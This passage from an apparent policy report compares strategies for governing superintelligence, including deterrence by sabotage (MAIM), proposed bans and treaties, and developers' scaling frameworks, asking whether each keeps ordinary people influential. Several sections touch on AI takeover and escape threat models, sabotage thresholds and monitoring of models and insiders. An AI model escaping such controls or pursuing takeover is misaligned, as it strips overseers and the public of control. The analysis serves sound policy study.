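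Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They argue that states would have reasons to attack each other's projects even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that an agreed ladder of responses is safer than improvisation. This is a convincing argument for MAIM over an unmanaged race, but a less convincing one for MAIM as the best option, because there are other ways to manage a race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself resilient enough to survive whatever a rival's AI can do, without trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. Mueller and Mazarr both worked with Rehman on the earlier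 RAND critique.

MAIM may also weaken over time. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence would slow both sides, which they welcome. But in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they warn that better defences could make hacking and covert sabotage useless. States would then have only missiles left, and every dispute would start near the top of the escalation ladder. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM conceded that limited visibility and unreliable attacks make it less stable than nuclear deterrence, and said that states would eventually have to deal with both problems.

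### What would count as success

Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent four things: one state gaining a monopoly on superintelligence, anyone losing control of it, terrorists obtaining AI that could help them kill on a large scale, and a war between great powers. They also want a balance of power in which each country is strong and prosperous. Almost all of their detailed measures are meant to prevent the four dangers.

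Although the plan compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence, MAIM is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it will hold "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement that is easier to verify. MAIM would succeed if the great powers reached that arrangement without a war or a runaway project. Hendrycks and Khoja don't describe who would be allowed to build superintelligence under it, or on what terms.

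Between countries, the governments of the great powers would decide what happens afterwards, each with a veto over the others' most dangerous projects. Inside each country, whoever already governs would decide. Wildeford and Delaney note that accepting MAIM would lock in the current balance of power and give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. That might be worth accepting to avoid a war, but people living under dictatorships would bear most of the loss.

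### Erosion, automation and a share of the computing power

Unlike Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss how people could slowly lose their influence. They describe three ways to lose control of AI: someone could release a dangerous system on purpose, a recursion (AI developing better AI) could go wrong, or control could erode as people delegate more and more decisions to AI.

The strategy has a strong answer to two of these. Non-proliferation is meant to stop the deliberate release, and MAIM is meant to stop the recursion. Neither does much about structural loss of control, which can happen without a terrorist or a bid for dominance. The closest thing to a remedy is the proposed laws on AI agents, which could stop an agent from lying or breaking the rules. But a country could become just as dependent on agents that behave perfectly. Superintelligence Strategy doesn't say how much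 dependence would be too much, so nobody could use dependence to judge whether the plan had failed.

The discussion of automation and political stability in Superintelligence Strategy goes further, proposing that governments make better-informed decisions and soften the effects of rapid job losses. But these proposals belong to the part of the strategy about competitiveness, and they aim for a country that stays stable under strain, which doesn't require that its people have a say in how it is governed. A government could keep the peace by making generous payments to people who no longer had any means of pressing it for more.

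The most interesting idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* is to spread access to computing power among the public. A government can stop cash payments, but computing power might give people some leverage if the economy ran on it and they could refuse to lend out their share. A few million citizens refusing together could have some of the effect of a strike.

Whether it worked that way would depend on the size and terms of the share. If people owned only a small part of the total, companies and ministries could ignore them. If the state could switch their access off, the share would in effect be an allowance. People short of money might also sell their share permanently to the first company that offered to buy it. Superintelligence Strategy presents the idea as a possible policy and doesn't make the strategy's success depend on it. The idea could become a success condition if the strategy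 specified how large the public's share must be and who, if anyone, may take it away.

### Inside a perfectly stable standoff

In a scenario where MAIM works better than *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts, American and Chinese inspectors visit each other's data centres, no one starts an intelligence recursion, and the two governments trust the system enough to stop worrying about surprise attacks.

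MAIM forbids a particular way of racing to superintelligence, but countries could still build AI that is good enough to do most office work, pilot drones and watch a population. Competitiveness encourages governments to adopt much of this. Each country would still have to decide who owns the automated businesses, whether the army needs soldiers who might refuse an order, and how the government raises money once wages are a small part of the economy. A Chinese official inspecting an American data centre would check whether it threatens China, and would have no reason to ask about these decisions or whether American voters can still influence the people who run it.

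The standoff could even make these decisions harder. Suppose voters in one country wanted to keep people in important jobs, partly to preserve their own leverage. Their government, perhaps acting in good faith, could reply that the rival was automating faster and that the balance of power depended on keeping up. It could also refuse to discuss its most advanced systems in public, arguing that the rival was looking for something to sabotage.

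However, a country at war or under foreign domination would have little chance to settle such questions well, and a few years without a recursion would give legislatures time to work on them. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, likewise treat international stability as making it possible to build an ecosystem that supports agency. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan would succeed by its own criteria even if nobody used the time to build one.

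## Not building superintelligence as success: A Narrow Path and the treaty proposals

Hendrycks and colleagues want rival states to deter each other from racing to superintelligence. *A Narrow Path* asks governments to agree that nobody will build it until people know how to control it. The plan is motivated by the risk of human extinction, and it calls for countries to coordinate their response because one power imposing a response on the rest would create other dangers.

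Two other proposals share this central idea but give different reasons for it. Researchers at MIRI have drafted an international agreement to halt AI progress, mainly because they fear that a misaligned superintelligence would take over. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to stop because AI would replace people, and he thinks much of the damage would follow even if the AI obeyed its instructions. (*AI 2040* also has a shutdown variant, called Plan S.)

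### The three phases

The first phase of *A Narrow Path*, called Phase 0 or Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should set up immediately. It is complete once these are strong enough that nobody should be able to build superintelligence for 20 years. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, explains the number in an October 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He says that with a definite figure, planners have to ask whether their measures would work for that long, not just whether they would help. He thinks governments and scientists could do the necessary work within 20 years, although he knows people who think it would take longer.

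The laws would forbid three kinds of AI: systems that improve other AIs, systems that can break out of the environment they run in, and systems whose abilities the developer can't limit in advance. Someone who builds a model to find tumours in scans can be fairly sure it won't hack a bank, but the developer of a general chatbot can't be sure of that, and may still be discovering new abilities a year after release.

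The ban on AIs improving AIs covers only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation rather than human-written code. ControlAI meant this limit to spare ordinary software, but a commenter on *A Narrow Path* pointed out that ChatGPT and nearly all other useful AI systems are found systems, so the rule is still onerous. Miotti's clearest example of what the ban should prevent is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, so the ban would require them to abandon the way they work.

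Developers would also need licences, with thresholds based on the computation used in training. To catch models that become very capable with little computation, examiners would test AIs against human remote workers on the same tasks. A model that outperformed the workers would count as having crossed a computing threshold. Each data centre would have a cap on its total computing power, so that a country that broke the rules would need years to train a much larger model.

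Phase 1, Stability, is complete when an international system can keep these limits in place despite rivalry between countries. An International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor computing power and check that each country enforced the rules. A second body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do more advanced research than private companies could, under the security governments use for military secrets. Once GUARD had shown that its results were safe, it would share them with member countries. This gives countries a reason to join, though Miotti says GUARD might release some results only to governments, because the same knowledge could help someone design a pathogen.

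In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers would build the scientific foundations for "transformative AI", which could automate much of the economy while remaining a tool under human control. They would develop a theory of intelligence, ways to measure it, and engineering methods that make a system safe by design. *A Narrow Path* sets no date for finishing this, and its summary gives no test for deciding when the science is good enough.

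### People's place in the third phase

The summary of *A Narrow Path* describes a future in which humanity ends disease and extreme poverty, has almost unlimited energy and travels through space. It says this future "requires us to be in control of that which we create", but doesn't say how the people in "us" would share that control. An AI that reliably obeyed a cabinet of twelve ministers could satisfy every technical goal of Phase 2.

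Miotti is more forthcoming in the interview. When the host asks what happens once machines can do both mental and physical work, Miotti says society will have to decide which areas it doesn't want to automate. He thinks political leaders should remain human, but wants people to settle such questions through democratic deliberation. He also told the Future of Life Institute that this technology concentrates power by default, because whoever controls it can automate huge amounts of labour and will gain enormous economic and military strength. GUARD is partly meant to stop a single country from keeping the benefits for itself.

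Miotti raises these questions, but GUARD answers only the one about relations between countries. It would send its results to national governments, and people would get whatever their own government passed on. The Safety Commission would check whether AI was under control, not whether the public controlled the people in charge of it.

The order of the phases makes this worse. Miotti says that even without superintelligence, "the vast majority" of labour will be automated at current rates, and he expects a completely different working environment within five to ten years. The plan doesn't turn to flourishing until the international system is stable. Companies might therefore have automated most jobs before citizens deliberate about which ones to keep for people.

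### Two other reasons to stop

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out MIRI's proposal. They argue that humanity could probably survive economic upheaval, cyberattacks and even AI-assisted dictatorship, but might not survive AI that could permanently disempower everyone. They say a halt is the only acceptable protection against takeover. It would also help with mass unemployment, misuse and instability between countries, so they expect some people to support it for those reasons alone.

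The proposed agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor any training run above $10^{22}$ operations, and nobody could exceed $10^{24}$. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The coalition would also ban research into better general-purpose AI and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. People could keep using AI that already existed.

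Aguirre (2025) centres *Keep the Future Human* on the replacement of people by AI, which he calls a "faster, smarter, cheaper alternative to people in our economy, our thinking, our decisions". Most workers would have nothing to sell that AI couldn't provide. People would stop understanding the systems they depended on, and machines would make or select nearly all the culture that most people consumed. He points out that safety filters don't prevent these harms, because they come from permitted uses of AI that make money for the companies providing it.

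Aguirre also describes how competition would take decisions away from people. A chief executive whose rivals use AI advisers has to use one too. The adviser thinks many times faster than the executive and keeps being right, until the executive's job is to click "yes, go ahead". This could happen even if the adviser were perfectly aligned. Aguirre also fears misaligned AI and doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence. He compares people attempting it to a fern trying to run General Motors.

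Aguirre proposes an initial cap of $10^{27}$ operations on the total computation that goes into any AI's output, and a limit on how fast the AI may run. Developers would face strict liability for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, wide generality and high intelligence, and executives could be personally liable. Systems that lacked one of these properties could qualify for milder rules. He endorses *A Narrow Path*, but thinks its more centralised approach would need even more political will than his own.

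The four questions from the start of the report get these answers:

| Question | *A Narrow Path* | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must not happen? | Superintelligence within 20 years | Superintelligence before its risks are under control, which could take decades | Superintelligence, or highly autonomous, general and intelligent AI without proof that it is safe |
| What must be attained? | Stable international oversight and a science of controllable AI | Alignment methods that experts trust, and strong controls on misuse | Powerful tools that people control, with widely shared benefits |
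| Where does the plan stop? | With the foundations for transformative AI in place | When the coalition lifts the restrictions | At a deliberate choice about whether to go further |
| Who decides afterwards, and what keeps ordinary people's say effective? | Democratic processes that people still have to design | A council that begins with the United States and China; no specific protection for citizens | Humanity as a whole, with AI tools to improve democratic debate |

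### Does a ban protect human influence by default?

A ban that held would protect people's influence in several ways:

- No superintelligent AI could take over.
- Nobody could use a superintelligence to seize power. Scher and colleagues think that on the current path perhaps one to ten people would control the first one, with little public oversight.
- AI research couldn't run away by itself and transform the economy in months, so legislatures would have more time to respond.
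- Governments couldn't hand decisions to a system so far beyond human understanding that nobody could check its work.

All of these are valuable, and the last two go beyond what a lead over China or a threat of sabotage would provide. But an employer can replace a clerk with AI that does the job acceptably and costs less, even if it doesn't outperform the best human experts at virtually everything. If people have influence largely because institutions need their participation, as *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues, then they can lose that influence to AI much less capable than superintelligence.

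By late 2026, AI had reached that lower threshold for some work. In its November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluation group METR found that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. These results show how much AI can do without being superintelligent, but METR measured the 27-hour figure on tasks with checkable answers, so it isn't evidence that AI could replace a nurse or a diplomat.

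The MIRI agreement would freeze general AI at roughly the level it had reached when countries signed. A freeze in 2025 would have left AI unable to do many office jobs, but each year of delay raises the permitted level. Companies would also keep finding uses for the frozen models for years, since reorganising a business around a new tool takes longer than buying it. The agreement explicitly exempts specialised AI such as self-driving cars, so new systems could still replace drivers.

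Delay could also cause problems because Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research. They warn that if such a model already existed, inspectors would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new ones, which would be more invasive. Leading laboratories now use AI for a growing share of their research, so the published version of the agreement may soon be too weak for its purpose.

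*A Narrow Path*'s test against remote workers could protect many jobs, because it would apply close to the point where AI can fully replace an office worker. This is hard to reconcile with Miotti's expectation that most labour will be automated anyway. Both could be true if employers chose AI that was slightly worse than their staff but far cheaper, or if they combined many specialised systems. In either case, people would lose their jobs even though the test showed that AI hadn't overtaken them.

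Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, although he is the most concerned about replacement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier. Aguirre would count more computation than a simple training figure includes, but models like these could probably stay within his cap. He says a cap is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it is quite low, and he relies on liability and licensing for the rest.

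The liability rules also have a gap. Aguirre would treat a highly capable, general system more leniently if it is passive, meaning it mostly can't act independently. The chief executive's adviser could be such a system. It might only answer questions, and the executive could still end up approving whatever it recommended. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover how much an organisation depends on AI as well as what the AI can do alone.

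Narrow systems could also replace some police officers and soldiers, since recognising a face or following a target doesn't take general intelligence. Scher and colleagues list surveillance and police-state oppression among the dangers of AI as a tool, but their limits on general AI would do little to restrict such systems.

Enforcing a ban also requires new powers. The MIRI researchers concede that governments could abuse the power to centralise computing, monitor training runs and track scientists. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards, and argue that letting a private company build superintelligence carries a much greater risk of dictatorship. Miotti adds that containing dangerous AI after it had spread to every household would take far more surveillance than watching a small number of data centres now. Both arguments are reasonable,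 but they only show that a ban is safer than the alternative, and the ban would still have to be made safe for citizens.

People in some countries could lose out altogether. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt, would let only member states run AI infrastructure that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-members would have no access to it, even for permitted uses. This is a strong incentive to join, but if a government refused, its citizens would be excluded by a decision they had no part in.

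A ban limits how far and how fast AI can replace people. The MIRI agreement would probably do this best, even though the proposal treats relief from unemployment as a side benefit. None of the three bans would keep people necessary by default, because each leaves in use a lot of AI that can do people's jobs.

### Putting off the question

Someone will eventually have to decide whether to build superintelligence and who should control it. A ban postpones both decisions, and it might not last long enough for people to prepare for them.

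Technical progress is one reason to doubt that a ban would last. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* sees the plan's main weakness here, because regulating and monitoring large data centres doesn't easily stop people from improving algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for the 20 years in *A Narrow Path*, the same result would take

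$$3^{20} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion}$$

times less computation at the end than at the start. Nobody should expect the trend to hold so neatly for so long, but even a few years of it would let developers do much more within a fixed cap. It would also bring dangerous training runs within reach of smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps of home computers. This is why the MIRI researchers would restrict research as well as computing power, though they describe such restrictions as normally a bad idea. A single invention could also upset the arrangement without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

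A ban could end sooner for political reasons, since a new government might withdraw or intelligence agencies might suspect a secret project. The MIRI researchers admit that leaders could then have to choose between the risk that someone else builds superintelligence in secret and the risk of cancelling the agreement to build it themselves. If the agreement collapsed this way, countries would resume the race with better chips than before and less trust in each other.

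Supporters of a ban reply that humanity can still decide to build superintelligence later, but may never be able to go back once it has. They add that people in 20 years should know much more about alignment, so a detailed plan for the end state would be largely guesswork today. Aguirre accepts that humanity may eventually want AI that is less like a tool and more like a wise benefactor, but wants humanity as a whole to make that decision deliberately. The MIRI researchers likewise want time to set up the institutions that would govern superintelligence.

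This is a good reason not to demand a complete blueprint before supporting a ban. It is a weaker reason to ignore what happens during the ban, because people could lose the power to choose while they wait. For example, a government could hold a referendum in 2046 on whether to lift the restrictions. But if by then it drew most of its revenue from a few automated companies that wanted them lifted, it could ignore a "no" vote much more easily than it could today.

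The rules for lifting a ban therefore matter. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement from late 2025 that called for prohibiting superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Their own suggested conditions include expert consensus about alignment but not public support. They say world leaders "may also wish" to require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power. Under the agreement as drafted, the American and Chinese governments could lift the halt once they were satisfied with the alignment research and the security controls, without asking their citizens or remedying any harm done to them in the meantime.

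## Acceptable risk as success: the developers' safety roadmaps

The proposed bans would mainly restrict a few companies. In their own safety frameworks, these companies assume that work on more powerful AI will continue, and they set terms for it. A developer names a dangerous capability and tests its models for it. If a model has or might have the capability, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the developer moves on to the next model and repeats the process.

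### A threshold worked through

Anthropic's current scaling policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI that people rely on heavily and could commit sabotage. The fourth, automated research and development, matters most for superintelligence because Anthropic intends it to mark when AI begins to dramatically speed up its own improvement.

A model can cross this threshold in two ways. It could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. Or AI progress as a whole could double in speed, probably because AI was doing the research. To see what doubling means, suppose that in a normal year developers train with three times as much computing power as the year before, and their methods become three times as efficient. That is a ninefold gain.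 Doubling the speed means fitting two such years into one:

$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

An invented year with a 40-fold gain would fall short, since

$$\frac{\ln 40}{\ln 9} \approx 1.7$$

and progress would be running at only 1.7 times its normal speed. Even an 81-fold gain might not be enough. It would also have to double the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and automation would have to be a plausible cause.

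The July 2026 revision also covers the case where AI does much of the research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed in that case. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could take over most of the work in a laboratory without crossing it, as long as some researchers remained hard to replace and the overall trend was steady.

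Anthropic plans to have several protections in place by the time any model crosses the threshold, including records of all its critical development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or other models. It would also test Claude's alignment systematically. Staff would write a Risk Report explaining whether the benefits justified the remaining risks, and at least one outside expert would review it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer would then decide whether to go ahead. The reviewer could publish a disagreement but couldn't block the decision.

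It is already hard to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold that starts this process. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic has since reworded the threshold twice, and acknowledges in the latest version of its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

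### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". As GovAI explains, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

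Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in the rewrite of 24 February 2026. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and separately what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic promises to argue for the second list but says it can't commit to following it alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

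Some of Anthropic's commitments to delay remain, but they depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their standard. Neither commitment covers the situation the rewrite was designed for, where several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to.

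In that situation, the policy lets Anthropic argue from "marginal risk", meaning that its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must explicitly approve this argument. Anthropic must also admit publicly that the absolute risk is high.

The policy now has separate success conditions for the industry and for Anthropic. The industry succeeds if catastrophic risk stays reliably low. Anthropic can comply with the policy even if the industry fails, as long as it explains why going ahead is still worthwhile. This is more candid than making a promise the company might have broken under pressure. But every developer could make the same marginal argument at once, and all of them would then continue. As a remedy, Anthropic suggests that outside bodies, probably regulators,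 decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

Anthropic's roadmap, as revised in May 2026, says that AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, months before the company's July 2027 target for a broad hardening of its security. Anthropic also reports that early discussions left it sceptical that isolated networks, one of Aschenbrenner's main demands, are feasible within the next year or two.

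### Which risks count

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is the most explicit of the developers' documents about what it leaves out. It sorts risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A mistake is harm that neither the user nor the AI intended or foresaw. Structural risks come from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, so changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system wouldn't have prevented the harm. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves mistakes largely to ordinary safety engineering and puts structural risks out of scope because they usually require new norms or institutions that a developer can't create by itself.

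Gradual disempowerment is a structural risk in this sense. A ministry that replaces its clerks with AI and a company that replaces its drivers may each be acting sensibly, and the AI may work as designed. The paper is a research agenda that doesn't claim to cover everything, so it can fairly leave structural risks out. Still, if every technique in it worked, AI would resist misuse and do what its developers intend, but the structural risks would remain unaddressed.

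OpenAI's main document is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of which dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses severe harms, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

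The framework has two levels for each category. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still preparing. Models from the Astra series have since become publicly available. This is consistent with the framework if the safeguards are good enough, because a dangerous capability calls for more protection and stops a release only if that protection fails. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 revision, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

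A capability has to pass five tests to count as a risk under the framework. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists them: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. These are sensible tests for deciding whether a model could help someone make a virus. The loss of human influence would do badly on them:

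- **Plausible and novel:** it would probably pass, since no earlier technology could replace people in so many roles at once.
- **Measurable:** nobody has an agreed test for it, and examining a model before release wouldn't reveal how much a country will come to depend on it.
- **Severe:** it might kill nobody and could accompany rapid economic growth.
- **Immediate or irreversible:** it would be slow, and people might learn that it was irreversible only when they tried to reverse it.

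OpenAI used these criteria to remove persuasion, a category that came closer to the problem. The first version of the framework tracked it, and the Critical level described AI that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and belonged elsewhere in its safety work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society would have to handle many aspects of persuasion but denied that this excused OpenAI, since the company could at least have kept studying it under the framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, which shows that a developer can define a threshold for it.

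Anthropic's four thresholds don't include manipulation of the public or dependence on AI, but they come closer than OpenAI's categories to covering a power grab. The threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power. The matching recommendation is that a developer should be able to show that even a malicious insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", couldn't use its AI to cause a catastrophe. This is a good rule, and Harris and Harris ask for something similar in a government project. However, Anthropic lists it as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan covers part of this standard through monitoring of insiders, but includes no commitment to meet all of it.

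### The Checklist

None of these frameworks has a final step. The fullest account of one by a laboratory researcher is Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024). Bowman leads a technical safety group at Anthropic, and the post is his own best guess at what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, must do for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well.

The plan has three stages. During the first, the developer has to keep up with the most capable models, because if it falls behind it can't influence events or study the relevant systems. It also has to make early transformative AI safe enough to use, with safeguards that would hold even if the AI were trying to cause harm. During the second stage, that AI does much of the remaining safety research, including the work needed to control its successors. The third stage begins once AI is broadly superhuman, and Bowman lists no tasks for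 it. He expects that by then governments will be deeply involved and the developer will have already made its most important decisions. If the developer still has major decisions to make, its main aim should be to hand them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them well.

Bowman's end point is more specific than Aschenbrenner's. It requires that the core safety problems be solved, and it says what kind of institution should handle the questions that remain. But it assumes that suitable institutions will exist. One commenter complained that the post leaves hard questions to outside institutions without discussing whether they will be able to answer them, or how developers could help, for instance by making AI better at philosophical reasoning. The problem is worse if AI has been weakening those institutions during the first two stages. A legislature that relied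 on the developer's AI to draft its laws and advise its members would be a poor judge of what to do with the developer's next model.

Another commenter on *The Checklist* proposed a different end point. Developers would first build AIs whose judgement and alignment people could trust at least as much as those of well-regarded humans. These AIs would have to make a real effort on questions whose answers are almost impossible to check. More than three years would then remain before anyone needed to build substantially superhuman AI to stay competitive, and the developers would use AI labour to gain as much of that time as possible.

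This would give governments better advice and more time to act on it, but it would also make the advice very hard to refuse. If ministers deferred to trustworthy AIs on every question they couldn't check, they would in practice hand over many of their final decisions. Whether the public kept any influence would depend on what the AIs were supposed to defer to.

Bowman's post partly answers both commenters. He says that it leans heavily towards technical research and emerging catastrophes because of his job, so it shouldn't be mistaken for a complete plan for society. Its modesty about the first two stages is also well founded. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog (2025) considers it unlikely that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they will know if they have. A laboratory that can't be sure of its own part has reason to concentrate on it. But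 Bowman's third stage, when people outside the laboratory find out whether they have a say, is the only one with nothing on the list.

### Claude's constitution and Amodei's essays

Developers have written about people's influence elsewhere, most fully in the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and behaviour the company tries to train. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help any person or group concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Since AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might once have refused to join a coup, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse in their place. Claude should judge legitimacy partly by whether someone gains power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly.

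The constitution also says Claude shouldn't manipulate people. Anthropic wants Claude to help them reason well by their own standards and to avoid fostering forms of dependence that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. These provisions come closer to protecting the public's ability to think for itself than anything in the scaling policies.

These passages are training aims, and the roadmap supports them with a goal, due in October 2026, of checking Claude's training data against the constitution and testing whether Claude's behaviour follows the constitution's spirit. That is more than good intentions, although Anthropic can revise both the roadmap and the constitution. The constitution's original text applied to the general-access Claude models and acknowledged that some specialised models didn't fully fit it, and a government that wanted an obedient army would presumably ask for a specialised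 model.

Even a perfectly trained Claude would solve only part of the problem. Refusal works when someone asks for something illegitimate, but a company that wants to automate its accounts department is making a lawful request, and Claude has no reason to refuse it or the many others like it. The constitution could stop a general from using Claude in a coup, but automation might already have ended the government's need for taxpayers.

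In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that its social and political systems may lack the maturity to use it. He argues that democracy depends on the leverage people have because the economy needs the population as a whole, and that the social contract may stop working if they lose it. His remedies include progressive taxation and giving by the rich, which would spread money more widely but wouldn't make the economy need people again. The essay gives Amodei's own opinion, and Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for this loss of leverage.

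There is also a dispute about whether Anthropic's leaders want people to stay in control in the long run. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Amodei recently denied that he or Anthropic supports a handover to AI, but thinks support for one is a reasonable inference from Amodei's earlier writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. The post also cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours handover, though this is one writer's estimate. Amodei's denial is better evidence of his stated position than an inference from older essays. But a denial in an essay doesn't bind a company, and Anthropic's scaling policy contains no rule against a handover.

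### OpenAI's principles and its in-house critic

OpenAI speaks of commitments more freely. The "first commitment" in its *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026) is to build AI in the service of humanity, which means empowering people broadly and not concentrating power among a few companies, governments or individuals. Its *Our approach to public policy* likewise promises to resist AI's potential to consolidate power. These are statements of purpose, because OpenAI doesn't specify how much concentration would be too much or what it would do about it.

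OpenAI's *Our principles* contains something closer to a stopping rule. The company expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to make sure serious "alignment, safety, or societal problems" are sufficiently solved before it goes further. Societal problems could include the loss of human influence, and a company that took this seriously could stop for that reason. But the document also says OpenAI can imagine having to trade off some empowerment in future, so readers can't treat empowerment as a fixed requirement either.

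The strongest statement on OpenAI's website, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), carries a disclaimer. Dean Ball heads the company's Strategic Futures team, which studies how a free society should change to preserve people's rights and agency. Ball warns that AI could free rulers from needing soldiers and taxpayers, and that people could then lose their influence while still voting regularly. Ball uses James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written guarantees with no power behind them, and says that no amount of growth or scientific discovery would be worth the long-run loss of individual autonomy.

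Ball's aim is a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. Ball doesn't want power spread as widely as possible, since a world where anyone could easily harm thousands of people would also be badly balanced. Human institutions should keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs", and people should keep their autonomy in using AI, even if that means somewhat less security and growth. This success condition goes well beyond OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which doesn't track concentrated power, the category of AI risk that Ball's team regards as the largest and most serious in the long run.

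The post represents its author's views, which OpenAI has not adopted as policy. A later essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), suggests one reason the gap persists. Published in November, it described a wave of serious software vulnerabilities discovered by AI and predicted that much AI policy would be made amid a succession of such emergencies. A framework built around tests and thresholds is well suited to emergencies but less suited to a change that never becomes urgent.

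### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

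For a measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity records how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to each word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next in a text of $N$ pieces, then

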